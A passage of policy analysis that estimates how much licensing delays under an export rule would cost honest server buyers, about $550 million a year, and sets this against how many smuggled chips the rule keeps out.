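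Licensing delays cost buyers money because servers lose value in the meantime. Suppose honest buyers in the five newly restricted countries order $10 billion of servers a year, each order waits 60 days for a licence, and a server loses a third of its value in a year. The delay would cost those buyers about $550 million, which is more than the budget requested for BIS.

Whether that cost is justified depends on how many chips the rule keeps out. If the rule alone produced the 120,000-chip reduction in the second row of the table, honest buyers would pay roughly $4,600 per chip kept out, about an eighth of a chip's price. If the smugglers moved to a sixth country instead, honest buyers would pay the $550 million without any reduction in smuggling.
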